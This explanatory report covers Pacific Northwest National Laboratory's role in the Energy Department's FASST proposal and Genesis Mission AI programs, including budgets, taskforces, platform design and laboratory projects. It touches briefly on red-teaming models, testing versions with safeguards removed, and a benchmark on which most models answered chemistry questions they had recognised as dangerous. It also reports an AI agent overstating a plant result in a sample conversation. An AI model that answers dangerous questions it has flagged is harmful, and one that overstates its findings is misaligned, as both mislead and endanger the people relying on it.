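# Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US Energy Department's FASST and Genesis Mission AI programs

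## PNNL and the FASST proposal, 2023 to 2024

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in Richland, Washington, is one of the 17 national laboratories that the US Department of Energy (DOE) funds. The nonprofit Battelle runs it for the department. PNNL has taken part in two department-wide artificial intelligence programs. DOE proposed the first, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), in 2024, but Congress never passed the bill that would have authorized it. The second, the Genesis Mission, began by executive order in November 2025.

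Besides its energy work, DOE maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons abroad, both through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Its laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), the bill meant to establish FASST. The department also has 34 user facilities, large scientific instruments and computers open to outside researchers.

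PNNL grew out of the research laboratories at Hanford, the plutonium works near Richland. Battelle took over the laboratories in 1965. PNNL still does nuclear work, along with work on the power grid, chemistry and biology. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists facilities including a radiochemical processing laboratory, an operations center for electricity infrastructure and a laboratory for environmental molecular sciences. PNNL has also worked on data analytics and visualization since the 1990s.

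In December 2023 the laboratory launched the Center for AI @PNNL, with Court Corley, its chief scientist for AI, as director. The center is a "virtual research hub" that coordinates AI work already under way across PNNL's sites and sets priorities for computing, tools and training. Corley told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that a fifth of PNNL's thousands of scientists and engineers were using AI. One of their specialties is physics-informed machine learning, in which researchers build known physical laws into a neural network. The laws limit what the network can predict, so it needs less data and computing time, and its output is easier to interpret. PNNL has used a method of this kind to automate grid optimization.

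### Three meanings of AI security

The word "security" covers three different jobs in this work, and it is easy to take one for another.

PNNL's usual example of using AI for national security is nuclear proliferation, where AI might help detect attempts to acquire weapons or the technology for them. PNNL (2024) described computer vision for geospatial analysis that relies on few-shot learning, a technique that lets a model learn from far fewer labeled examples than usual.

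Protecting AI systems means keeping models and the data people enter into them safe from theft, leaks and tampering. A scientist who pastes unpublished results into a free chatbot risks leaking them, even if the chatbot is otherwise harmless.

Corley said in an interview for FedScoop's *Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wants to curb AI’s worst side effects* that the national laboratories should evaluate whether AI models could expose information about chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

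Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. A model can pass every test for dangerous chemistry and still leak its users' data. A model trained on classified weapons data might be very useful to the NNSA, but that training would also make it worth stealing.

### What DOE proposed

DOE announced FASST on May 7, 2024, at the AI Expo for National Competitiveness in Washington. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* reported that Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk asked the audience to imagine a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) that "speaks physics and chemistry". Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, said the program would take on problems that private companies would not or could not invest in. DOE released its roadmap for the initiative on July 16. The Department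 of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) stated the aim of building "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems".

The program had four pillars: AI-ready data, computing, trustworthy models and applications. The fullest account of how they fitted together is *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a set of slides from May 2024 by Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory.

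Stevens's plan began with the hundreds of petabytes of scientific data that DOE's facilities had accumulated, which staff would have to gather, clean and convert before training models on it. He warned that delays in this work would hold back everything else. Staff would then train foundation models on new computers, which he wanted kept separate from DOE's general-purpose supercomputers so that AI training would not reduce other scientists' time on them. Staff would also check the models for reliability, consistency with physical law and resistance to manipulation. Finally, engineers would adapt the foundation models to hundreds or thousands of applications, each for a single task such as running an experiment or speeding up a simulation.

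Stevens divided the models into two families, open-science and national-security. The bill that senators introduced that July made the same division, calling for the responsible release of open-science models and requiring DOE to keep classified national-security models secure. The families are separate because a model can reproduce parts of its training data, so one trained on classified data needs the same protection as the data. Stevens listed eleven possible subjects across the two families, including the electric grid, biological systems, materials and chemistry, and nuclear security. Several match PNNL's traditional fields, though he did not assign subjects to laboratories.

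FASST's security aims covered all three jobs described above. Axios listed modernizing the nuclear stockpile and protecting the electric grid as early uses of AI. The NNSA was already "red-teaming" models, attacking or misusing them on purpose to find their weaknesses, under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Divyansh Kaushik, a vice president at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, warned in Axios that housing all of DOE's classified models in one department could give adversaries "a single point of attack". He also called the plan arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative.

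### The numbers in Stevens's sketch

Stevens's slides also gave a rough plan of deliverables for each fiscal year from 2026 to 2030. DOE did not adopt the plan as policy, and its July announcement repeated none of these targets.

| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Domain foundation models | Applications | AI exaflops | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
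| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

An exaflop is 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, and "AI exaflops" count the lower-precision operations that AI uses. The slides are not always consistent. One slide calls for 200 AI exaflops for training and another 200 for running finished models "in next few years", but the yearly schedule reaches a total of 200 only in 2028.

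The data target was 1,000 trillion tokens over five years. A token is a small unit of training data, such as a piece of a word. Stevens put the training set of Llama 3, which Meta released that spring, at 15 trillion tokens, so DOE's collection would have been about 67 times as large. He divided the total among 15 fields, from 3 trillion tokens for computer science to 100 trillion each for fusion, cosmology, reactors and a few others. The shares add up to exactly 1,000 trillion, which suggests that he fitted them to the total. He ended the heading above them with a question mark.

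The computing target is easier to judge against a benchmark that appears in the slides. Biden's executive order required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Stevens equated that to 10 exaflops running for 100 days, and the sum holds: 10^19 operations a second for 8.64 million seconds comes to about 0.9 × 10^26. With the 1,000 exaflops planned for 2030, the same training run would take

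10^26 operations ÷ 10^21 operations per second = 10^5 seconds,

or about 28 hours. With the 20 exaflops planned for 2026 it would take about 58 days. Both figures assume machines at full speed, and real training runs well below peak. At 40 percent of peak, for example, the 28 hours become about 70. The shorter time also assumes that all 1,000 exaflops could work on one model, whereas Stevens meant to spread the hardware over several sites and use much of it to run finished models.

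According to a rule of thumb in the slides, training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter, or adjustable number, in a model. Training a trillion-parameter model on all 1,000 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10^27 operations, which would take about 69 days on the full 2030 system at peak speed. So the data and computing targets were roughly matched in scale, although the plan for a dozen specialized models did not require training any one of them on all the data.

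Stevens thought DOE would need about 2,000 more staff. He estimated that developing and evaluating each foundation model would take around 100 people, according to the American Institute of Physics, so twelve models would have occupied about 1,200 of the new staff. He gave no total cost, but Kaushik expected the program to need tens of billions of dollars over five years. DOE had requested $455 million for AI in fiscal 2025, 53 percent more than it spent in 2023.

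### What PNNL did

In July 2024, PNNL (2024) stated that it had "partnered" with DOE to support FASST. Publications from DOE and PNNL list no FASST budget for the laboratory and no FASST project specific to it. This is unsurprising because FASST had no appropriation of its own. Stevens had pointed out that the executive order gave DOE a mandate to pursue the program's goals only with existing funds.

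At the May expo, PNNL researcher Robert Rallo gave a live demonstration of one of the laboratory's own AI projects, PermitAI, a test bed for language models that specialize in environmental policy. PNNL was building it with DOE's Office of Policy to speed up the environmental review of infrastructure projects, a process Corley described as very paper-heavy. Mitchell-Jones (2024), in *PNNL Showcases AI Innovations at National Competitiveness Expo*, reported a standing-room-only crowd. The laboratory's accounts from 2024 give no measure of time saved.

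PNNL also co-wrote two reports that DOE cited that spring, one on research directions in AI for energy and one on machine learning in power systems. The energy report probably had some influence on FASST, because the July text of the bill required the Energy Secretary to plan the program in line with a 2024 laboratory report, *AI for Energy*, which appears to be the same document. MeriTalk reported that when DOE published its roadmap, it named a battery material that PNNL had found with Microsoft as an early success of AI at the laboratories. The material uses 70 percent less lithium, but the work predated FASST.

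PNNL's clearest example of protecting data was its "AI incubator", a secure sandbox for generative AI. After an onboarding course, staff could use an internal copy of ChatGPT, running on OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, without sending their work to public services that might train on it. The laboratory tried to make its own tools good enough that staff would not want outside ones, which it did not ban. By the time of the 2024 FedScoop interview, about 2,000 staff had received AI training and PNNL had funded 25 seed projects in a year. Quentin Kreilmann, a technology strategist at the laboratory, said fewer people were using the riskier outside services, but gave no figures. PNNL packaged the onboarding program for other DOE laboratories to use, which may have been its most practical contribution to the department's AI plans that year.

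### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The Department of Energy's founding statement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), lists PNNL and nine other national laboratories as members, along with the defense, homeland security and health departments. Members were to develop new tests, assess risks jointly and red-team advanced models in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

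Jessica Baweja and Nathan Hodas represented PNNL. Baweja, an applied research psychologist, led the Center for AI's work on AI literacy, and Hodas led its investment in generative AI. Baweja said the taskforce would let experts evaluate models before their release (PNNL, 2024).

TRAINS continued after the administration that created it left office. The Commerce Department re-established the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the model itself could do. According to NIST's *CAISI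 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. NIST did not attribute any of the evaluations to TRAINS or to a particular laboratory, so PNNL's share of the work is unknown.

It became harder to follow during 2026. CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the center, funded at $10 million a year, had no permanent head by November and had stopped publishing its research. Some testing is also now classified. An executive order of June 2026 set up a secret assessment of models' hacking abilities and gave the director of the National Security Agency the final decision on which models it covers.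 The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director also sets the standard, with no outside check.

That October, Scale AI publicly released DualChem, a set of 600 questions developed with CAISSI about chemistry knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models. The best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly, and most models answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dangerous. TRAINS was meant to help develop this sort of benchmark, but FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) doesn't mention a role for the taskforce or PNNL.

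### The DOE AI Act and the end of FASST

FASST depended on Congress for funding. On July 10, 2024, six days before the roadmap came out, Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced the Department of Energy AI Act. According to Utility Dive, the bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. The annual amount was about five times DOE's AI request for fiscal 2025.

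The bill they introduced followed the four pillars closely. It also would have required DOE to choose national laboratories competitively to run at least eight AI research centers, each with at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. PNNL could have applied for one. A separate program would have evaluated and reduced the safety and security risks of AI, in consultation with the defense, homeland security and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies.

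The Senate energy committee replaced the bill's original text with an amended version and approved it on November 19. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar two days later, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). Neither chamber voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

DOE asked for public comments on FASST by November 11, 2024, days after the presidential election. According to Energy Communities Alliance's *What Does the Reconciliation Bill Mean for the Department of Energy?*, Congress settled the year's budget in March 2025 with a stopgap law that held most energy and water programs at their 2024 level. That left little room for a large new program. By May 2026, DOE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page opened with the Genesis Mission, which combines the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI in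 a single system. FASST had proposed to build on the same assets.

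## The Genesis Mission's design and PNNL's role in running it

### The AI Jam

On February 28, 2025, while FASST was lapsing in Congress, PNNL and eight other national laboratories held the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam". It was a one-day trial of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Scientists asked the models hard questions from their own fields, judged the answers and gave the companies feedback. More than 100 people took part at PNNL, according to the laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025). Their subjects ranged from cybersecurity and power grid optimization to soil microbe sampling.

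OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* counted about 1,500 scientists across the nine sites, more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts. These figures don't measure how good the answers were. PNNL's article promised a follow-up report and included early reactions. Nathan Hodas said the day "won over a lot of AI skeptics", and Nancy Washton, a PNNL chemist, said she could do five times as much when working with AI.

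In a smaller pilot at Argonne in November 2024, researchers recorded 180 conversations with o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. *EAIRA* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI research assistants, reports that half of the researchers rated the model's solutions strong or exceptional, but only 21 percent found them notably novel. These ratings were users' opinions and, according to the paper, did not identify which scientific skills the model had or lacked.

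The companies also benefited, because the terms that Argonne National Laboratory (2025) published for the Jam allowed them to train and evaluate models on the approved record of the sessions. The Genesis Mission is based on a similar exchange, in which companies supply general-purpose models and DOE supplies expert problems and data.

### The executive order

President Trump launched the mission on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order directs the Energy Secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that joins DOE's supercomputers, data, AI models and automated laboratories.

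DOE's announcement, which PNNL reprinted in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), named three goals. The energy goal covers nuclear power, fusion and the grid. DOE emphasized quantum technology in the discovery science goal. The national security goal includes developing defense materials and keeping the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable.

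DOE also promised to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order does not include that target, and the announcement did not explain how DOE would measure it. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, offered some measures to a House committee that December. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) lists them as computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' problem-solving ability and the number of scientists adopting the models. DOE could do well on all four without doubling scientific output.

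The order set deadlines in days from its signing, which work out as follows.

| Due | Task for the Energy Secretary |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | Submit at least 20 science and technology challenges to the White House |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add outside datasets securely |
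| July 22, 2026 | Review which laboratories can run AI-directed experiments |
| August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026 | Report to the president, and then every year |

The platform must follow federal rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside collaborators who use its data, models or computers must also comply with privacy and export-control law, and DOE must vet every user.

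The order does not require anyone to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, even though it makes biotechnology a priority field and calls for automated experiments. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) warned in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that AI and laboratory automation can make dangerous pathogens easier to manipulate, and noted that the White House had not finished revising its biosafety rules. The failed DOE AI Act would have given the department its own program for evaluating such risks. Without it, this testing falls mainly to other bodies, including the TRAINS taskforce, to which PNNL belongs.

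DOE attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Gil said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) that teams had used AI to attack and defend the platform "from day one". That work protects the platform from intruders but does not show what a legitimate user could do with the models.

### How a request moves through the platform

The fullest public description of the platform is Peer-Timo Bremer's *A National Security AI Platform*, a set of slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The platform relies on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps such as running software or choosing an experiment. Suppose a scientist wants a strong magnet that needs fewer rare elements. In Bremer's design, the work would go roughly like this:

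1. The scientist types a request. Planning agents break it into tasks and assemble a team of specialized agents.
2. One agent gathers background from DOE's data, and another uses a large language model to propose candidate materials. The language model may run in a company's cloud or on DOE's own computers.
3. DOE's specialized models predict how the candidates will behave. Further agents set up detailed simulations of the best ones on supercomputers and estimate how uncertain the results are.
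4. Another agent sends the most promising candidates to an autonomous laboratory, where machines make and measure them.
5. The measurements join the shared data and help to improve the models. The planning agents then revise the plan and begin the next round.

The last step is the reason for building one platform instead of a collection of tools. Bremer argued that companies have strong reasoning models but not enough scientific data to improve them, while DOE has the instruments to produce that data.

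Parts of this chain worked in the spring of 2026. At a three-day hackathon in April, a researcher asked an agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, in one sentence to train a small model on Polaris, an Argonne supercomputer. The agent wrote the program, moved the files, submitted the job and reported the result in under two minutes. The task was MNIST, a beginner's exercise in recognizing handwritten digits, so it tested the connections, not the science. In a harder trial, an agent moved an existing model from one supercomputer to another in 55 minutes, fixing six errors in the process.

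*ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026) also listed problems to fix before October. Users still needed a separate account at each facility, and staff were approving access by hand. Agents sometimes could not tell a stalled job from a running one. This mistake wastes time on a supercomputer, but it could ruin an experiment in a laboratory.

### Five pillars and 26 challenges

DOE divides the technical work among five teams, which it calls pillars. Three of them build the platform: the infrastructure pillar provides computers, networks and security, the data pillar prepares scientific records for AI, and the models pillar develops agents and specialized models. The national challenges pillar applies the platform to specific problems, and the partnerships pillar brings in companies, universities and other agencies. Brian Spears of Livermore is the technical director. His deputy is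 Rick Stevens, who drafted the FASST plan.

The challenges also go back to the FASST period. DOE offices submitted 134 proposals for "AI Lighthouse" problems in late 2024, according to Argonne National Laboratory (2026). Reviewers selected 33 and merged them into 26 areas. DOE published its list of 26 challenges in February 2026.

The Genesis Mission's challenges vary widely in how easily anyone could judge success. For nuclear power, DOE wants AI to help deliver plants at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Another challenge is to turn old nuclear reports, photographs and drawings into searchable data. Others have broad titles, such as "Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality" and "Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories". More agencies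 joined the mission in summer 2026, and the list grew to 33 challenges, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

### The staged plan and progress by December 2026

Bremer's slides gave the platform a theme for each fiscal year.

In fiscal 2026, the focus would be automation. DOE would deliver a first working version of the platform and put it through a security review. DOE would also run workflows with hundreds of agents, some working on a task for several days, and open a shared data store that agents could read and add to.

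The plan for fiscal 2027 was closed-loop autonomy, in which workflows would run through repeated rounds of the cycle under automated control. DOE expected to measure faster work at scale for the first time that year.

In fiscal 2028, AI agents would run whole facilities with the help of digital twins, which are software replicas of the equipment, and the facilities' output would improve the AI.

The plan was still a draft. One item for 2028 has the note "better define this". Another 2028 item is to double scientific productivity, which DOE had publicly promised to do only within a decade.

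DOE reached the first milestone, a working version of the platform, in the summer of 2026 and showed it in a prerecorded video at a Washington summit on July 22. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the demonstration followed several delays and that its format disappointed some of the audience. The platform had a single sign-on, meant to spare users from needing separate accounts. It also had a Model Access Gateway, where users choose a company's model and get a key to it without arranging a purchase. DOE said 278 newly funded research teams would get access to the platform. In September the gateway was open only to approved teams with Phase I awards, the mission's grants for short trials, according to American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*.

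The order had called for a demonstration on an actual challenge. Aires Tide comes closest. It is a test vehicle that the weapons laboratories designed with AI and supercomputers and dropped from 32,000 feet in two flight tests that May. NNSA (2026) called it the platform's "first tangible demonstration" and said it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, but published no cost figures to support the comparison. The announcement doesn't mention PNNL or describe the kind of closed loop shown in Bremer's slides.

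Whether DOE met the other targets for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, is less clear. Accounts of the July demonstration omit how many agents ran together and for how long. Corley had reported in May that 2,048 nodes of Argonne's Aurora supercomputer processed 1.4 billion tokens in 35 minutes with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. That rate, about 670,000 tokens a second, is enough to serve many agents at once, but it does not show that agents can do useful work for days.

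Data remained a bottleneck, as Stevens had warned in 2024. In November 2026, Gil said that making existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

### PNNL's posts

Court Corley, who directs PNNL's Center for AI, leads the models pillar with Earl Lawrence of Los Alamos. The pillar is meant to combine companies' most advanced models with DOE's specialized ones, for both open science and national security. These two purposes probably explain the pairing, since Los Alamos is a weapons laboratory and PNNL belongs to DOE's Office of Science. The infrastructure, data and partnerships pillars each pair leaders in the same way.

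Corley is also deputy director of the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), under Stevens. DOE awarded Argonne National Laboratory $30 million for ModCon in December 2025. Argonne's *ModCon* calls the consortium the cornerstone of the mission's work on models and data. ModCon began with 16 seed teams, each developing AI for a field such as fusion, microelectronics or the power grid. PNNL leads the biology team and contributes to six of the seed projects, according to PNNL's *ModCon Projects*.

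Four core teams support the seed teams, so that each seed team does not have to build its own tools. One core team develops shared AI methods. Another collects good ways of using AI in research and keeps a leaderboard of models. A third sets data standards, and the fourth negotiates partnerships and intellectual property.

Nathan Hodas leads the work on shared AI methods, called baseline AI research and development, with Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its products include tools for evaluating models and a framework for running agents. Hodas also heads the effort's security and safety group, and five of the eight members Corley listed in May are from PNNL. The group is building agents to check other teams' models. The first agent compiles a file on a model from its code, design and sample outputs. Others then estimate how uncertain the model's predictions are, look for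 ways to attack and defend it, and help explain its answers. A team can run the checks on a laptop or automatically while it develops the model. Through this work, PNNL has its most direct influence on whether the mission's models are trustworthy, but Corley's slides included no results from the tools.

The American Science Cloud (AmSC) hosts what ModCon builds and connects it to DOE's data and computers. Four laboratories shared $40 million for AmSC. The Department of Energy's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026) describes it as an environment to which laboratories contribute tools and services, with no central set of servers. AmSC also includes commercial clouds. According to PNNL's *Genesis Mission*, Robert Rallo is AmSC's principal investigator, and Roger Cass leads the effort to link commercial clouds to it. A third PNNL researcher, Dave Florey, is the liaison between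 ModCon and AmSC.

The cloud work matters because a single request may need a language model in a company's data center, a simulation on a DOE supercomputer and measurements from a laboratory instrument. PNNL has also had to work across separate systems, though on a smaller scale. In January 2026, Scott Godwin, who directs its Center for Continuum Computing, said the laboratory had more than 500 separate computing environments near where data is collected, with different staff, procedures and classification levels.

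Godwin also described PNNL's investment in "assured autonomy", meaning autonomous systems that are reliable and safe enough for people to trust them with experiments. PNNL was assembling a group of specialists in autonomous experimentation, which he called the "pit crew". "The question is how you move fast without compromising trust," he said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a 'Storming Phase' Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). Assured autonomy is so far more an aim than a standard, since he named no test that a system would have to pass.

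### How the design differs from FASST's

Stevens's FASST plan centered on a dozen foundation models that DOE would have trained itself. In the Genesis Mission, companies' models do much of the general reasoning. DOE "starts where industry stops", in the words of Bremer's slides, and adds what the companies lack, including scientific data, simulation codes, laboratories and hundreds of smaller specialized models.

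This change came more from how DOE carried out the order than from its text, which still calls for foundation models in each scientific field. By 2026 it was a practical choice because the platform could offer strong reasoning models in its first year without waiting for DOE to train its own, and DOE can replace them as better ones appear.

Using commercial models makes DOE dependent on suppliers, because a workflow built around a model may stop working or give different results if the company withdraws or alters it. DOE also can't send classified data to an ordinary commercial cloud. One solution is to run the model on a laboratory's own computers. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for the three weapons laboratories.

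DOE is also pursuing models that it can control more fully. In August 2026 it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative and asked researchers and companies for advice on it (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so a laboratory can keep a copy, adapt it and run it on its own machines for as long as it likes.

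## PNNL's Genesis Mission projects and their results

PNNL's roles in the Genesis Mission concern the mission's shared systems, but the laboratory also does research within it. In February 2026, PNNL (2026) named three example projects, on nuclear materials, biology and the power grid. By early December, only the biology project appears to have produced a paper with measured results, and that paper was written by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, not at PNNL.

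### ACMAS and the nuclear stockpile

PNNL leads Autonomous Characterization of Materials Across Scales (ACMAS), which is part of the NNSA's effort to modernize the nuclear stockpile. The NNSA wants faster and more efficient ways of making weapon materials. But a uranium alloy made by a new process can behave differently even with the right composition, because its properties also depend on its microscopic structure. Before the weapons program adopts a new process, someone has to show that the material behaves like the old one, which takes a lot of microscopy. Aaron Luttman, senior advisor to ACMAS, said the work has to go "orders-of-magnitude" faster for the country to have a "truly agile deterrent".

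The main instrument is the scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons over a surface to form an image. Ordinarily, a specialist studies each image and decides where to look next. In ACMAS, AI agents would image a large sample, analyze the data, choose the next measurement and repeat, with little or no human help. For example, they might scan a uniform area at low magnification and return to an unusual patch for a closer look. Most of the saving would come from not recording the whole sample in fine detail.

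Luttman said PNNL had processed fewer than 10 samples of one important uranium alloy in three years. By the end of the project he expects it to analyze 10 every three months. Three years contain 12 such periods, so the new rate would be

(12 × 10 samples) ÷ (fewer than 10 samples) = more than 12 times the old one.

That is about one order of magnitude, but "orders of magnitude" implies at least a hundredfold increase. If the old rate was close to 10 samples in three years, a hundredfold increase would be more than 80 samples every three months.

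PNNL has claimed much larger gains for an earlier automated microscope, AutoEM. According to PNNL's *Microscopy for Nuclear Energy Materials*, it can do in one hour what used to take a team 1,000 hours. That figure covers taking and processing images, but staff also have to prepare and handle each sample. If imaging takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

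1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/1000).

Even with a microscope that fast, ACMAS would reach its target of 12 only if imaging had taken more than about 92 percent of the original time (*f* ≈ 0.92), or if staff sped up the other steps too. This may be why the target is so far below AutoEM's figure.

PNNL does not appear to have published a paper or a sample count from ACMAS. The project's announced target covers only speed. For the stockpile, whether the agents reach the same conclusions as a specialist matters at least as much, since missing a rare defect could lead the NNSA to accept a bad process.

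### OPAL and AMP2

PNNL, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley run the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), a network for automated biology. PNNL's contribution includes the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2), newly commissioned at its Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory. AMP2 automates experiments on microbes that live without oxygen. Industry uses such microbes to make chemicals, fuels and biomaterials, but they are awkward to study by hand because air can kill them.

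This research is hard to automate partly because different instruments produce different kinds of data about the same microbe. A mass spectrometer produces peaks that correspond to the masses of molecules, while a gene sequencer produces strings of DNA letters. In a related ModCon project, PNNL is building separate language models for mass spectrometry and for DNA from microbial communities. Its partners will help cross-train them with other models so that the combined system learns which peaks correspond to which genes, proteins and functions. Chris Oehmen, a technical lead at PNNL, said a scientist could then ask a question in terms of peaks and get an answer in terms of genes.

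Oehmen also wants the agents to weigh several goals at once. For example, a microbe might grow fastest at one exact temperature and acidity but stop growing if either shifts slightly. A researcher looking only for speed would choose those conditions, but an agent with data on many conditions could look for growth that is both fast and stable, which would be more useful in an industrial tank. Oehmen said the aim was to run better experiments as well as more of them.

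In another project, led at PNNL by Scott Baker, language models turn written laboratory procedures into automated workflows. PNNL expects this to reduce manual work and human error but gives no measurements. It also has not published figures on AMP2's speed or discoveries.

OPAL's first detailed results come from Oak Ridge's automated greenhouse. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day experiment on 360 pennycress plants exposed to nickel. Cameras photographed the plants, and a vision model on the Frontier supercomputer outlined each one so that software could measure its traits. Biologists then questioned an AI agent, which wrote and ran code to find the answers in the data.

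Previously, a scientist spent about 12 hours analyzing such an experiment and got results only after the experiment had ended. The new system extracted roughly 100 times as many traits and cut analysis time about 600-fold, which works out to a little over a minute. Answering questions about data already processed took 3 to 10 seconds. When the agent needed new image analysis, it took about five minutes for eight plants, or up to two hours if other users were waiting for Frontier.

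Getting answers during the experiment also let the biologists intervene. In May, the agent detected that the leaf area of five plants had fallen by more than 30 percent within a day and suggested checking their water. Technicians watered them, and by the next morning four had recovered.

The evaluation measured the agent's speed, not its accuracy, and at least one sample conversation includes a questionable answer. The agent listed the five plants with the largest leaves and said that the top one, which had received nickel, was "well above the control plants". But two of the other four had received no nickel, and their leaf areas were within 3 percent of the top plant's. Participating biologists expected the system to at least double their productivity on work limited by analysis. That would match DOE's promise for American science, but it is a forecast and covers only one kind of work.

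The Oak Ridge system has general safeguards. A person must confirm a plan before the agent runs it on Frontier, and a logging service records the agent's decisions, code and data, adding less than 1 percent to running time. In these accounts, neither Oak Ridge nor PNNL has described biosecurity safeguards, such as limits on which organisms an agent may work with or checks for dangerous genetic designs, though they may have them. The uses PNNL has announced, such as making specialty chemicals and recovering minerals from seawater, are fairly benign, but safeguards will matter more if its agents go on to engineer organisms, as the laboratory plans.

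### The power grid

The grid project is part of ModCon. The National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory) leads it with Argonne and Oak Ridge. PNNL is one of six supporting laboratories.

Grid operators must balance supply and demand without overloading any line, and they now rely largely on experience and limited data. Marcelo Elizondo, a technical lead at PNNL, said operators reviewing data for electricity markets can have as little as three hours to make important decisions. The project's AI would help them review this data and judge whether the system will stay reliable.

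The team plans to gather more than 200 terabytes of data and release a large foundation model with physical laws built in. The data, some of it proprietary, will include records from grid control systems, past failures and stress tests. Operators will then test the model on planning, forecasting and decision-making. PNNL is combining physics-based simulations with the AI's training and working on ways to train and validate the models. It is also responsible for work on cybersecurity, reliability assurance and making the model's output interpretable. The project has not published a test with operators, but other research from 2026 shows that its task is hard.

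Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, tested three existing foundation models on calculations of how power moves through a grid. All three became less accurate when demand went beyond the range in their training data. Adding a line to a grid reduced their accuracy more than removing one. When the added line was long enough, two of the models did worse than the "DC" approximation, a simplified calculation that engineers have used for decades. This is a serious weakness because grid operators need help most when conditions are unusual. Data on past failures and stress tests could reduce the problem, but no dataset will contain every emergency.

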